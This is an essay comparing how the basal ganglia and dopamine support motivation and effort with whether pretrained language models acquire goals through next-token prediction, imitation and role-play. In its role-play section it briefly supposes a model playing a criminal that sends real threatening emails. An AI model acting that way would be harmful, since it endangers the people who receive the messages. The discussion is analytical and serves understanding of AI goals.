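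It is hard to be sure that damage to the basal ganglia themselves causes the loss of motivation. *Function of the basal ganglia as revealed by cognitive and motor disorders* points out that strokes, tumours and injuries rarely stay within them. Many of the lesions in Bhatia and Marsden's survey extended into the internal capsule, a thick bundle of fibres that runs between the nuclei. Some of these fibres connect areas involved in emotion, and *Abulia following penetrating brain injury during endoscopic sinus surgery* notes that cutting them can also cause abulia. Carbon monoxide and cardiac arrest deprive the whole brain of oxygen, so a scan that shows damage only in the pallidum may miss damage elsewhere.

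The simple account of the circuit also doesn't easily explain why patients with damage to the globus pallidus lose motivation. The inner part of the globus pallidus is one of the output nuclei that normally hold actions back, so destroying it should make action easier. Levy and Dubois (2006), in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, propose that the damage instead stops the basal ganglia from amplifying relevant signals, so the frontal cortex receives them too weakly to turn them into action.

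### Effort that ignores the size of the reward

*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2008) tested whether these patients fail to turn an expected reward into effort. The study compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit and damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not on medication. In one task, the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, participants could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal causes slight sweating.

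Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007) found in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* that people normally squeeze harder for larger sums, even when they can't report how much money is at stake. The Parkinson's patients also varied their force with the money. The patients with auto-activation deficit did not, although they followed instructions about force just as well and their skin responded about as strongly to the money.

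Weak muscles or a failure to understand the task can't easily explain this. The skin responses suggest the money had some emotional effect, though arousal is not the same as wanting the money. With only 13 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences in skin response. Because the comparison group had Parkinson's disease, which also disrupts the basal ganglia, the study doesn't show how close the patients' other responses were to those of healthy people.

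The patients did well when the instruction specified how much force to use, but badly when they had to choose the force according to what it would earn. The experimenters prompted them in both tasks, so a prompt alone did not restore normal behaviour.

Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, describe a similar patient, KD, a 41-year-old man who had had strokes in the inner pallidum on both sides. His intelligence and movements were normal, and he was not depressed. But he lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit, and although he had loved music, he never set up his music system after moving flat.

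KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and had to move his eyes to a target when it turned green. The reward shrank with every millisecond of delay:

reward in pence = 150 × e^(−t/100)

Here t is the time since green in milliseconds. Moving after 63 milliseconds earned about 80 pence, and moving after 248 milliseconds earned about 13 pence. People need about 200 milliseconds to react, so they could win large amounts only by preparing to move before the light changed, which risked a 10-pence fine for moving too early. Healthy volunteers made early movements on 42% of trials, while KD made them on 8%.

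KD might have been cautious because of the fines, so a second task had none. Moving quickly earned money towards one side but not the other. Healthy volunteers were 13 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side, while KD was only 1 millisecond faster. Drugs that act on the dopamine system later made him more responsive to reward and less apathetic, so the strokes had not permanently removed his ability to work for rewards.

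### Lost activation or lost goals

A patient who sits still all day may want nothing, or may want to do something but be unable to start. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who seem to fit the second description. They often talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. The man at the lawn mower may also have wanted to mow, since he had apparently taken hold of it.

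Other patients seem to have lost more than the ability to start acting. Habib describes a retired police officer with small strokes in the basal ganglia on both sides of his brain who never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without it. When someone fed him, he ate dishes he used to dislike with as much apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. Food seems to have lost some of its value to him, as well as its power to make him act.

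Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man with a tumour pressing on his basal ganglia who dived into his pool, stopped swimming and sank. He knew that a few kicks would bring him up, but he didn't make them until his daughter jumped in to save him. He learned nothing new from her arrival about how to swim or what would happen if he didn't. The story doesn't show whether he had lost the goal of staying alive or still had it but was no longer moved to act on it.

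A version of outcome devaluation might distinguish a lost ability to start actions from weakened desires. A patient would eat one food until full, then be asked to choose between that food and another. A patient who had lost only the ability to start should choose the other food, because the question would prompt the choice. A patient whose desires had weakened might choose either.

Drive can also recover separately from planning, memory and reasoning. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a 26-year-old man, LD, who became completely inert after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. Between 15 months and three years afterwards, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He began to choose films and go shopping by himself, but he still did poorly on tests of planning and mental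 flexibility. The travelling salesman recovered his memory and reasoning within a year but remained inert. Two patients with different injuries can't establish that separate circuits are responsible, but their recoveries are hard to explain if motivation is just a by-product of thinking well.

### Prompted patients and prompted models

Like the professor waiting for his neurologist's first question, a language model has skills and knowledge that it doesn't use until it receives a prompt, and it stops once it has answered.

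The resemblance between the professor and a language model is weak evidence of a shared cause, because many things wait for input, including pocket calculators. The professor was awake and physically able to act, and he had started things for himself all his life, so his inactivity needs an explanation. A language model is normally silent between requests because it does no computation then, not because a part is missing. Even in people, damage to the caudate, pallidum, thalamus or cingulate can produce much the same inactivity, so the behaviour alone doesn't identify its cause.

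The man at the lawn mower moved as soon as his son spoke, too quickly to have relearned anything. He still had what he had learned about mowing, including whatever past rewards had taught him, but lacked something needed at the moment of acting. This is some evidence that the basal ganglia supply a readiness to act as well as learning. In a language model, that readiness might have to come from something other than reinforcement fine-tuning, such as a program that keeps sending the model new prompts.

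## How drugs that alter dopamine change learning and effort

After an outcome, dopamine seems to change what an animal has learned. It also seems to affect how much effort the animal makes while choosing and acting, so it may be part of what the man at the lawn mower lacked at the moment of acting. Le Heron and colleagues link the effect on learning to changes in dopamine that last 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the effect on effort to slower changes in its background level.

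Drugs let researchers study dopamine's roles in both learning and effort in people. The brain converts levodopa into dopamine. Dopamine agonists activate dopamine receptors directly, and antagonists such as haloperidol block them. These drugs act for hours, so someone who takes one before a task usually has altered dopamine both while learning and while using what they have learned, which makes many of the results hard to interpret.

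### Learning from gains and from losses

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and most patients take levodopa, a dopamine agonist or both. *By Carrot or by Stick* (Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly, 2004) tested 30 patients and 19 healthy people of similar age. Participants chose between two symbols at a time and learned after each choice whether it was right. In the easiest pair, symbol A was right 80% of the time and symbol B 20%. The other pairs were split 70% to 30% and 60% to 40%.

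Someone could learn to prefer A to B because A usually wins or because B usually loses. To separate these possibilities, the experimenters later paired A and B with the other symbols, without feedback. Choosing A would show learning from good outcomes, and avoiding B would show learning from bad ones. Patients on medication were better at choosing A, while patients who had skipped their medication were better at avoiding B.

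Frank and colleagues explained this through the two pathways of the basal ganglia. Medication keeps dopamine high, which may hide the dips that normally follow a bad outcome, so patients learn less from their mistakes. Without medication, the dopamine bursts after good outcomes may be too weak for patients to learn much from them.

However, as *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* notes, the medication made no visible difference during the learning trials. It made a difference only later, when patients chose without feedback, so the drugs may have changed how they used what they had learned. Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues (2017) separated learning from later choice in *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease*. They had 18 patients learn on or off medication and tested them a day later, again on or off.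 Medication did not shift the balance between learning from good and bad outcomes. But patients who had learned off medication remembered less accurately the next day, so dopamine may help preserve what someone has learned.

In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006) gave levodopa to 13 healthy people and haloperidol to another 13. Participants chose between two symbols, one of which won £1 on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. In another pair, the symbols lost £1 at the same rates. People on levodopa won more than people on haloperidol (£66.70 against £61.00), but they did not lose significantly less (£26.70 against £28.90).

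In brain scans, the striatum also responded more strongly to wins and missed wins under levodopa than under haloperidol. Compared with a placebo group, the responses looked as if a £1 win were worth £1.29 on levodopa and £0.71 on haloperidol. When Pessiglione and colleagues put these figures into a standard learning model, it reproduced people's choices well.

In the model, each outcome moves the value of the chosen symbol towards the reward received, and the person then chooses by comparing values:

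chance of choosing the better symbol = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−difference in value ÷ T))

T sets how random the choices are. Suppose T is 0.3 and someone has fully learned the values of both symbols. If a win is worth £1, the values are 0.8 and 0.2, and the person picks the better symbol 88% of the time. If a win is worth £1.29, the difference in value grows from 0.6 to 0.77, and the person picks the better symbol 93% of the time. If a win is worth £0.71, that falls to 81%.

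But leaving the win at £1 and dividing T by 1.29 would give the same 93%. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether levodopa made people learn more from each win or rely more on what they already knew. The scans favour the first explanation, since the drugs changed how the brain responded to the outcome itself.

The wider literature is less clear than these two well-known studies. *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state* combined 37 studies of learning from reward, with 1,059 patients and 593 healthy people. Patients on medication learned more slowly than healthy people, with a medium effect size, while patients off medication did not differ significantly from healthy people. Only four studies compared the same patients on and off medication, and together they found no significant difference. Experiments that stimulate dopamine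 cells in rats at the moment of reward are better evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal, because researchers control when the signal occurs.

### Mice that cannot make dopamine

In *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995), Zhou and Palmiter report striking evidence about drive. They disabled a gene in mice that dopamine cells need to make dopamine, but the cells and their connections looked normal. The mice were born healthy but became inactive and stopped feeding a few weeks later. Within minutes of a levodopa injection, they moved around and ate more than ordinary mice.

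Without levodopa, these mice starve even when tasty food is freely available. This can't be only because they never learned to look for food, which is how *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* explains it. Researchers keep the mice alive with daily injections of the drug, so the mice find and eat food every day, but they still become inactive when each dose wears off. Whatever they learn about food on levodopa is not enough to keep them feeding without it.

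*Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to test what mice that lack dopamine can learn. Caffeine makes these mice move and eat without replacing the missing dopamine. In an earlier experiment, mice on caffeine explored a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. They entered the arms at random while on caffeine, but preferred the correct arm on their first day with levodopa. They had learned where the food was without dopamine, but needed dopamine to act on what they had learned.

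The same method gave a different result with levers. Ten mice on levodopa first learned to press either of two levers for food. The experimenters then made only one lever work and marked it with blinking lights. Over 12 daily sessions, the five mice given levodopa came to prefer the working lever, while the five given caffeine did not. When the caffeine group switched to levodopa, they improved gradually over several days, so they had probably learned little about the levers while on caffeine, though they improved somewhat faster than the first group had.

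Poor motivation could have caused even this failure to learn. After a successful press, the mice on caffeine wandered around the cage before they came upon the pellet. Any learner would have trouble connecting a press with food that came so much later. An animal with too little drive may therefore learn less because it less often reaches the food soon after pressing.

The mice are not completely inert, however. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* found that 72 hours after their last dose, they still started eating and spent about as long at it as ordinary mice, but ate less. They also had trouble with hard pellets. Some of the starvation may therefore come from difficulty eating rather than from a failure to want or approach food.

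### Easy food and costly food

A rat may stop pressing a lever for food because it is weak, full or confused, or because it doesn't find the food worth the work. Salamone and Correa (2012), in *The Mysterious Motivational Functions of Mesolimbic Dopamine*, review experiments that separate these possibilities by giving the rat a choice. In one, the rat can press a lever for a food it likes or eat ordinary chow from the cage floor. Untreated rats mostly press the lever, but after a moderate dose of a dopamine antagonist they press much less and eat much more chow.

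These doses don't change how much the rats eat overall, or which food they prefer when both are free. Drugs that suppress appetite reduce lever pressing without increasing chow eating, and feeding the rats beforehand reduces both pressing and chow eating. The rats on the antagonist were still hungry but had switched to food that took less work.

Other experiments used a maze with four pellets in one arm and fewer in the other. In some versions, the animal had to climb a barrier to reach the four pellets. Subtracting a penalty for climbing from the number of pellets reproduces the results, if we assume the penalty is one pellet for a healthy animal and three for an animal with low dopamine.

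| Choice | Healthy animal | Animal with low dopamine | What animals with low dopamine did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pellets or 2, no barrier | 4 against 2 | 4 against 2 | Still preferred 4 |
| 4 behind a barrier, or 2 | 3 against 2 | 1 against 2 | Chose 2 more often |
| 4 behind a barrier, or none | 3 against 0 | 1 against 0 | Climbed the barrier for 4 |
| 4 or 2, both behind barriers | 3 against 1 | 1 against −1 | Still preferred 4 |

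The first three rows summarise rats that had lost dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, and the last summarises mice on haloperidol. The animals could climb, remembered where the food was, and still preferred more food to less. The numbers are illustrative. The same pattern could appear if every pellet became less valuable to the animals while the effort of climbing mattered as much as before. The results with chow make this explanation less likely, because feeding the rats beforehand, which makes food less valuable, had a different effect from the drugs.

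Low dopamine seems to reduce animals' willingness to work for a reward more than their willingness to wait for it. Rats without accumbens dopamine earn food normally when each press delivers a pellet, but they give up sooner when a pellet takes many presses. Adding a wait of 30 to 120 seconds does not make them give up sooner, although results for delays are less consistent in other tasks.

Salamone and Correa also cite a 2010 experiment in which rats that had lost accumbens dopamine remained sensitive to outcome devaluation. So in rats, the drive to work hard for food can weaken while choices remain goal-directed.

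Researchers haven't settled whether dopamine has this effect in the accumbens. When Robinson and colleagues used a virus to restore dopamine mainly to the dorsal striatum of dopamine-deficient mice, the mice learned the lever task and worked as hard as ordinary mice, even when they had to press 300 times for six pellets. But these mice had lacked dopamine since birth, so they may have adapted in ways that adult rats can't.

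### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking a reward from wanting it. Liking is the pleasure an animal gets from the reward. Wanting, in his sense, is the pull of a reward or a cue for it, which grabs the animal's attention and draws the animal toward it. Berridge and Terry Robinson call this pull incentive salience. Berridge argues that the common description of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical confuses wanting with liking.

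Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. According to Salamone and Correa, removing dopamine from the accumbens or from the whole forebrain does not weaken the response to sweetness, and raising dopamine does not strengthen it. Drugs that block dopamine also don't consistently reduce the high that people report from drugs of abuse.

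Evidence from animals with excess dopamine also supports the distinction between wanting and liking. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* studied mice with a mutation that keeps dopamine levels high. When they ran down an alley for a sweet reward, they left the start box sooner, paused less, and resisted distractions better than ordinary mice, but their facial reactions to sugar were no more positive. They also learned the task in fewer trials, so the experiment separates wanting from liking more clearly than from learning.

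"Wanting" here is narrower than the everyday word, since a person can want to finish a tax return without feeling any pull towards it. Dickinson, Smith and Mirenowicz (2000), in *Dissociation of Pavlovian and instrumental incentive learning under dopamine antagonists*, tested whether both kinds of wanting need dopamine.

Researchers measured the pull of cues with an effect called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. A rat learns that a signal comes with free food and, separately, that pressing a lever earns food. If the signal then comes on while the rat is at the lever, the rat presses more, even though the signal was never paired with pressing. Two dopamine antagonists, pimozide and flupenthixol, reduced this effect.

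The same drugs left incentive learning intact. Rats could still learn what a food was worth by eating it while hungry or full, and what they learned still affected how much they pressed. *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes on dopamine signaling* later found the same division using flupenthixol.

This result is the strongest evidence against treating dopamine as the source of goals. If blocking dopamine weakens the influence of cues on behavior but leaves an animal's knowledge of what an outcome is worth, then the evaluation behind goal-directed action depends largely on something else. Lesion experiments suggest that the basolateral amygdala and insular cortex are better candidates. Dopamine may still matter for pursuing a goal, because a rat whose dopamine is blocked may know what food is worth and still not climb a barrier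 to get it.

### Treating lost motivation

If people can lose drive while keeping their knowledge and values, a drug might restore their motivation without retraining. The case of KD, a patient who became apathetic after strokes in the inner pallidum, partly tests this. Adam and colleagues found that levodopa partly restored his sensitivity to reward. A dopamine agonist worked better, and he also became less apathetic in daily life. But he was only one patient, and the drugs could have improved his learning during the tests as well as his drive.

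Animal experiments give more direct evidence that dopamine supplies drive. Arnts and colleagues describe animals that stopped eating, drinking and moving normally after researchers damaged their dopamine pathways, much like people with akinetic mutism. Apomorphine, a drug that activates dopamine receptors, reversed these effects. It activates the receptors regardless of what the animal has just done, so it can't signal which action earned a reward. It could restore behaviour only by letting the animal use abilities it already had.

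The evidence in patients is thinner. *Disorders of diminished motivation*, by Spiegel, Warren and colleagues, describes a 47-year-old woman with severe akinetic mutism after a brain haemorrhage. She began taking methylphenidate, which raises dopamine and noradrenaline, and was fully alert within five days. Her apathy score fell from 84 to 5 by the time she left hospital. But she was also recovering from surgery and a recent delirium, and was taking a second drug that may have helped. The paper also reports that drugs acting on a different chemical, acetylcholine, reduced apathy in 24 of 26 studies of patients with dementia and similar conditions. Most of those studies did not hide which treatment patients were getting.

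### Compulsions under dopamine agonists

Too much dopamine activity can cause the opposite problem. Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively after starting a dopamine agonist, often with no history of such behaviour. Spiegel and colleagues list compulsive behaviour as a side effect of the agonists pramipexole, ropinirole and rotigotine.

The largest well-known survey, published by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues in 2010, covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Among them, 13.6% had at least one of these four problems, and 5% had a gambling problem. The rate of having at least one problem was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among the others. A survey taken at one time can't prove that the drugs caused the difference, but doctors often see the behaviour subside after they reduce or stop the agonist.

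Dopamine's role in learning or its role in motivation could explain this. Pessiglione and colleagues suggest that excessive dopamine makes rewards seem larger than they are, so a gambler learns too much from each win. Frank and colleagues add that the gambler may learn too little from losses, because the drug hides the dips in dopamine that losses cause. In Berridge's account, the drug makes a casino or gambling website more tempting before the person has placed a bet. The gambling should ease soon after the person stops the drug if the cause is heightened motivation, but continue for some time if the cause is only what the person learned. Doctors' reports of recovery fit the motivation account better, but many patients recover slowly enough for relearning to play a part.

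These patients also show that drive can increase without goals improving. Many keep gambling even though they know it is ruining them.

### Dopamine and planning

In 2012, Klaus Wunderlich, Peter Smittenaar and Ray Dolan gave healthy people levodopa before a two-step task and found that it did not strengthen model-free control. On the standard account it should have, because dopamine trains stored values.

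In this kind of task, each first choice usually leads to one second stage and occasionally to the other. Suppose choice A usually leads to the red stage but this time leads to blue, where the person wins. A model-free learner repeats A because A came before a win, whereas a model-based learner switches to B because B is more likely to lead back to blue. Levodopa made people behave more like the model-based learner.

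Madeleine Sharp and colleagues reported a similar pattern in Parkinson's disease in 2016. Patients off medication used model-based choice less than healthy people did, and medication restored its use. Neither the disease nor the medication clearly changed model-free learning. But when Nils Kroemer and colleagues gave levodopa to healthy people in 2019, it reduced model-free control and did not detectably increase model-based control. The effect on planning is therefore uncertain. Levodopa also reaches the prefrontal cortex, where it could improve memory for the structure of a task without changing the basal ganglia's teaching signal.

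Dopamine may also influence which options people try. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* tested 34 patients shortly after they took levodopa and another 34 shortly before their next dose, in a task with many options whose rewards followed a hidden spatial pattern. Patients with low dopamine explored more to gain information, but their choices were no more random. A drug could therefore change which options someone samples, and so how much they earn, without changing how much they learn from each reward.

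### Teaching and drive compared with fine-tuning

The evidence only partly supports the idea that brief bursts of dopamine control learning while the background level controls effort. Salamone and Correa note that fast releases also occur while trained animals are pressing a lever, so they could affect effort too. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes mice whose dopamine cells could not fire normal bursts. They learned poorly in mazes and lever tasks, and poor performance did not explain the deficit. But *Synaptotagmin-1-dependent phasic axonal dopamine release is dispensable for basic motor behaviors in mice* reports that mice with a different mutation, which greatly reduced fast dopamine release, learned to poke their noses into a hole for food at the normal rate. Perhaps simple tasks don't need the fast signal, or the little that remained was enough.

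Dopamine can change what an animal will do in future, and can also determine whether it acts now on what it already knows. Several experiments separate these two roles. Mice given caffeine learned where the food was but didn't go to it until they were given levodopa. Apomorphine restored behaviour but couldn't produce learning about a particular action.

"Adding reinforcement learning" to a predictor could therefore mean adding a teaching process that makes successful outputs more likely next time, or adding a signal that keeps the system working for an outcome while it acts. Reinforcement fine-tuning is clearly the first, since it changes the weights after a score, and the model normally receives no such score in use. Fine-tuning might still make a model persist, but it would do so through learning, whereas levodopa gets a starving mouse to eat within minutes by letting it use abilities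 it already has.

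## What a pretrained language model learns by predicting text

The argument from the brain is right that a pretrained language model, like the cerebellum, learns from errors in its predictions. But a base model can act as if it had goals even before anyone trains it with rewards. People wrote much of its training text while trying to get something done, so when a program generates text from the model's predictions, the result can read like the work of someone with a goal.

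### The prediction loss

At each point in the training text, the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log(probability of the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over trillions of tokens.

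Suppose the text so far is "The rat pressed the", the next word is "lever", and each word is one token. If the model gives "lever" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

| Possible next token | Model's probability | Target | Target − probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| lever | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 |
| button | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| bar | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The network computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The last column shows each possible token's error, which is the target minus the output, as in the supervised rule. These errors show which scores should rise or fall to reduce the loss, and in what proportion. Backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts it.

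The loss does not depend on whether a token leads to a good outcome. Suppose that in some chess position, 70% of the players in the training text made a sound move and 30% made the same blunder. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it gave the sound move 0.99 and the blunder 0.01, the average loss would rise to 1.39. A base model that continued the game would therefore blunder about 30% of the time, unless the earlier text suggested a stronger player.

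### Cerebellum or cortex

Like the cerebellum, a pretrained language model uses information about recent events to predict what comes next, then learns from what actually happens. Both also repeat one kind of circuit many times.

Ohmae and Ohmae (2024), in *Emergence of syntax and word prediction in an artificial neural circuit*, built a small network modelled on the cerebellum's layout and trained it to predict the next word. It had 3,000 input cells, one for each word in its input vocabulary, a middle layer representing Purkinje cells, and 3,000 output cells, whose activity indicated how likely each word was to come next. A pathway from the output back to the input carried information about earlier words, and a separate pathway, like the climbing fibres, carried the error. After training, the correct word was among the network's top five predictions about 40% of the time.

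The middle layer's activity also came to separate subjects from verbs and objects with 96% accuracy, although neither the input nor the teaching signal contained any grammar. So a circuit organised like the cerebellum can learn abstractions from prediction alone, but a simulation can't show that the real cerebellum learns language this way.

The case for the cortex starts from predictive coding, a theory that each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below and receives the errors back. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction as a form of the same process. *Brain-AI convergence* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2026) reviews evidence that the cortex predicts upcoming words while people listen, and that its higher language areas predict more abstract features, such as the kind of meaning the next word will have. Cortical activity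 also resembles activity inside models trained on next-word prediction more closely than activity inside other language programs. This resemblance is only modest evidence of a shared mechanism, because the person and the model are processing the same sentences.

Modern language models also use attention, which weights each earlier token according to the context. Ohmae and Ohmae argue that the cortex does something similar at every level, while the cerebellum gives fixed weights to very recent input.

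| | Cerebellum | Cortex, according to predictive coding | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What corrects the prediction | The next sensory input | Activity from the level below | The actual next token |
| Where the error arises | In the inferior olive | At every level | At the output |
| What the system repeats | The circuit around each Purkinje cell | A circuit with many internal loops | A block with an attention unit and a small network |
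| How it uses earlier input | Fixed weights on recent input | Flexible, depending on context | Flexible, depending on context |

A language model differs from both brain structures in that it processes a whole stretch of text at once, whereas the brain receives words one after another. The model also has no body. Rao and colleagues add that it lacks a separate network for choosing actions, copies of action commands to guide its predictions, and memory for particular past events.

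A language model seems closer to the cortex than to the cerebellum, because it learns a broad model of its input and uses context flexibly. This weakens the argument from the brain. People can lose the cerebellum and keep their goals, so a predictor that resembled only the cerebellum might well have no goals. But rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex stop adjusting their actions to the value of the outcome, so if pretraining builds something like cortex, it may build part of what goal-directed action requires.

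### What the cerebellum contributes to language

The cerebellum takes part in language, but its role is still unclear. In *The cerebellar components of the human language network*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) used brain scans from more than 800 people, covering 26 kinds of task, to find four cerebellar regions that respond to language. One, at the back of the cerebellum on the right, responded to language but not to arithmetic, music, movement or faces. The other three also responded to some tasks without language.

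The selective region of the cerebellum behaves much like the language areas of the cortex. According to The Transmitter's *Cerebellum responds to language like cortical areas*, it is active when people understand or produce language, and it responds more strongly to complex or surprising sentences. The cortical areas also respond more strongly to surprise, so although this response would fit a circuit that signals prediction errors, it doesn't show that the cerebellum has a distinct function. The region responded less than the cortex did to grammatical nonsense, which suggests it may perform a different computation. MIT News' *A satellite language network in the brain* reports that the researchers think it unlikely that the region duplicates what the cortex does.

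Brain scans can't easily separate the cerebellum's own processing from signals it receives from the cortex. In *The cerebellum specializes for language*, Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026) tested how far the cerebellum's language regions depend on the cortex by studying two people. One lacked most of the left temporal lobe, and the other was born without a left hemisphere, which normally sends signals to the right side of the cerebellum. The right cerebellum responded to language in both people, so it doesn't need the usual input to develop this response, although signals from the intact right hemisphere might have reached it by another route.

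The effects of damage give a better idea of how much each structure matters. John (2026) points out in *New Study Sheds Light on the Brain's "Extended Language Network"* that damage to the cortical language areas can cause a profound loss of language, while cerebellar damage usually causes subtler problems. So the cerebellum may help predict words, but nobody has shown that it could support a general model of language by itself.

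### Goal pursuit by imitation

To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The system thus uses predictions of what someone else would write next to produce its own output.

Suppose the training text includes records of programmers fixing bugs. A programmer makes a change, the test fails, and the programmer tries something else. To predict the next line well, a model has to infer what the programmer wants and what has already failed. Given the start of a similar record, it can continue with further attempts and switch approaches when one fails. Switching approaches after a failure is a sign of goal pursuit, and it appears here without any training on rewards.

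A language model may learn to imitate how people make choices as well as what they write. A strong chess player chooses moves by working out what they lead to, so a model may need to work out some of the same consequences to predict those moves accurately. Pretraining could then produce a crude form of model-based choice in a system trained only to predict text. Good moves alone don't prove this, because the model could instead have learned which moves usually follow which positions.

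Imitated pursuit also differs from ordinary pursuit. If 40% of programmers in similar records give up after a third failure, a perfect predictor will also give up 40% of the time. Unless another program runs the test, the model will write the test result too. It may write that the test failed, because that is a likely next line, even though the programmer wants the test to pass.

### Turning observations into behaviour

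In the forum post *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". When the next letter in the training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same context.

A base model needs no motive to imitate, but Byrnes argues that people do. When someone watches another person, their brain predicts sights and sounds, but when they act, it sends commands to their muscles, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. In his account, people imitate because they want to, and this desire ultimately comes from reward. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, but avoid it if a person they despise does it.

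In another of Byrnes's examples, an observer watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want ice cream or want to fit in. A base model trained on many descriptions of people like Ahmed would become more likely to write about joining the queue, without needing the desire that leads people to do so.

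Ohmae and Ohmae think that brains may reuse predictions in a similar way. They cite recordings of cells in the human prefrontal cortex that are active both when people listen and when they speak, and propose that the circuits that predict other people's words also help to plan one's own. But shared circuits don't show that predicting a word is enough to make someone say it. People can usually guess the end of a friend's sentence without saying it aloud, so something else must determine when they say the words they predict.

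The cerebellum, as Byrnes describes it, is a closer parallel to a language model. If it learns to send a signal slightly before the rest of the brain would have, its prediction becomes an output, as a language model's does. But the cerebellum predicts signals from its own brain, which already serve that animal's needs, while a language model predicts text by millions of writers who wanted different things.

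Byrnes estimates that imitation explains 99% of a current language model's skilled behaviour, and gives an admittedly made-up example about a hard mathematical proof. The chance of writing a correct proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after all the reward training. Pretraining would then have multiplied the chance by 10⁴⁷, and reward training by only 300. Byrnes measures this on a logarithmic scale, where pretraining accounts for 95% of the improvement. But someone who needs a proof would care more about the rise from 0.1% to 30%. The example shows that a model has far less to learn from reward training when it starts as a good imitator, but not that what reward training adds is unimportant. Byrnes also warns that imitation may explain less as developers use more reward training.

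### Goals that belong to a character

If a base model can continue the words of a hero and a villain equally well, it seems odd to say that the model has the goals of either. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest that the goals belong to the characters the model plays. They build on the pseudonymous writer Janus, who called such a model a simulator and the characters simulacra. In their view, the simulator (the base model plus the procedure that picks tokens) has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own.

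Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has normally chosen one. A language model can write the same words without having chosen an object, then give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits those answers. In the same way, the model never settles on one character. The text so far rules out some characters, but many others remain possible.

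This explains why a base model's apparent goals can change so easily. A few lines of new text can turn a helpful assistant into a jealous lover, because stories contain both kinds of character. It also explains why the model has no secret goals of its own behind the characters. Nothing in the prediction loss favours a plan that lasts from one document to the next.

The view has limits, some of which Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge. If a model playing a criminal can send real emails, the victim receives a real threat, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one then looks "a little moot". The lack of commitment in 20 questions is also easy to fix, since the model could write its object in notes hidden from the player. A goal written there could guide behaviour for as long as the notes remained in the context.

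Saying that the model is playing a character also doesn't explain the computation behind its behaviour. If the model has to work out the consequences of actions to play a good planner, it is really planning, even if the character is fictional. One could still deny that the model wants the outcome, but the system as a whole is selecting actions that lead to it. The role-play account also applies most clearly to base models, which can play almost any character. Further training might make one character so stable that its goals are hard to distinguish from the model's, and telling them apart requires behavioural tests.

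### Language models as unusual active inference agents

According to a theory called active inference, animals reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense by changing either their predictions or the world. For example, someone who predicts that their hand will be on a cup can correct the prediction or move the hand to the cup.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models fit this theory except that they mostly can't perceive the results of their actions. A model's text can affect the world when people publish it, follow plans in it, or feed it into other software. Some of the results end up online, where developers collect text to train the next model. Models could therefore make the world's text more like their predictions, but this feedback is slow and incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become faster and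 more complete as developers train on conversations with users or update models continuously. They predict that models would then become more agentic, even if no one intended this.

Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues see a deeper difference between animals and language models. They argue that animals learn their models of the world through purposeful action, which gives them a sense that things matter, while language models learn from text that someone else produced. Kulveit and colleagues, writing partly in response, argue that this difference is a matter of degree and may mostly disappear as models get more direct feedback on the effects of their actions.

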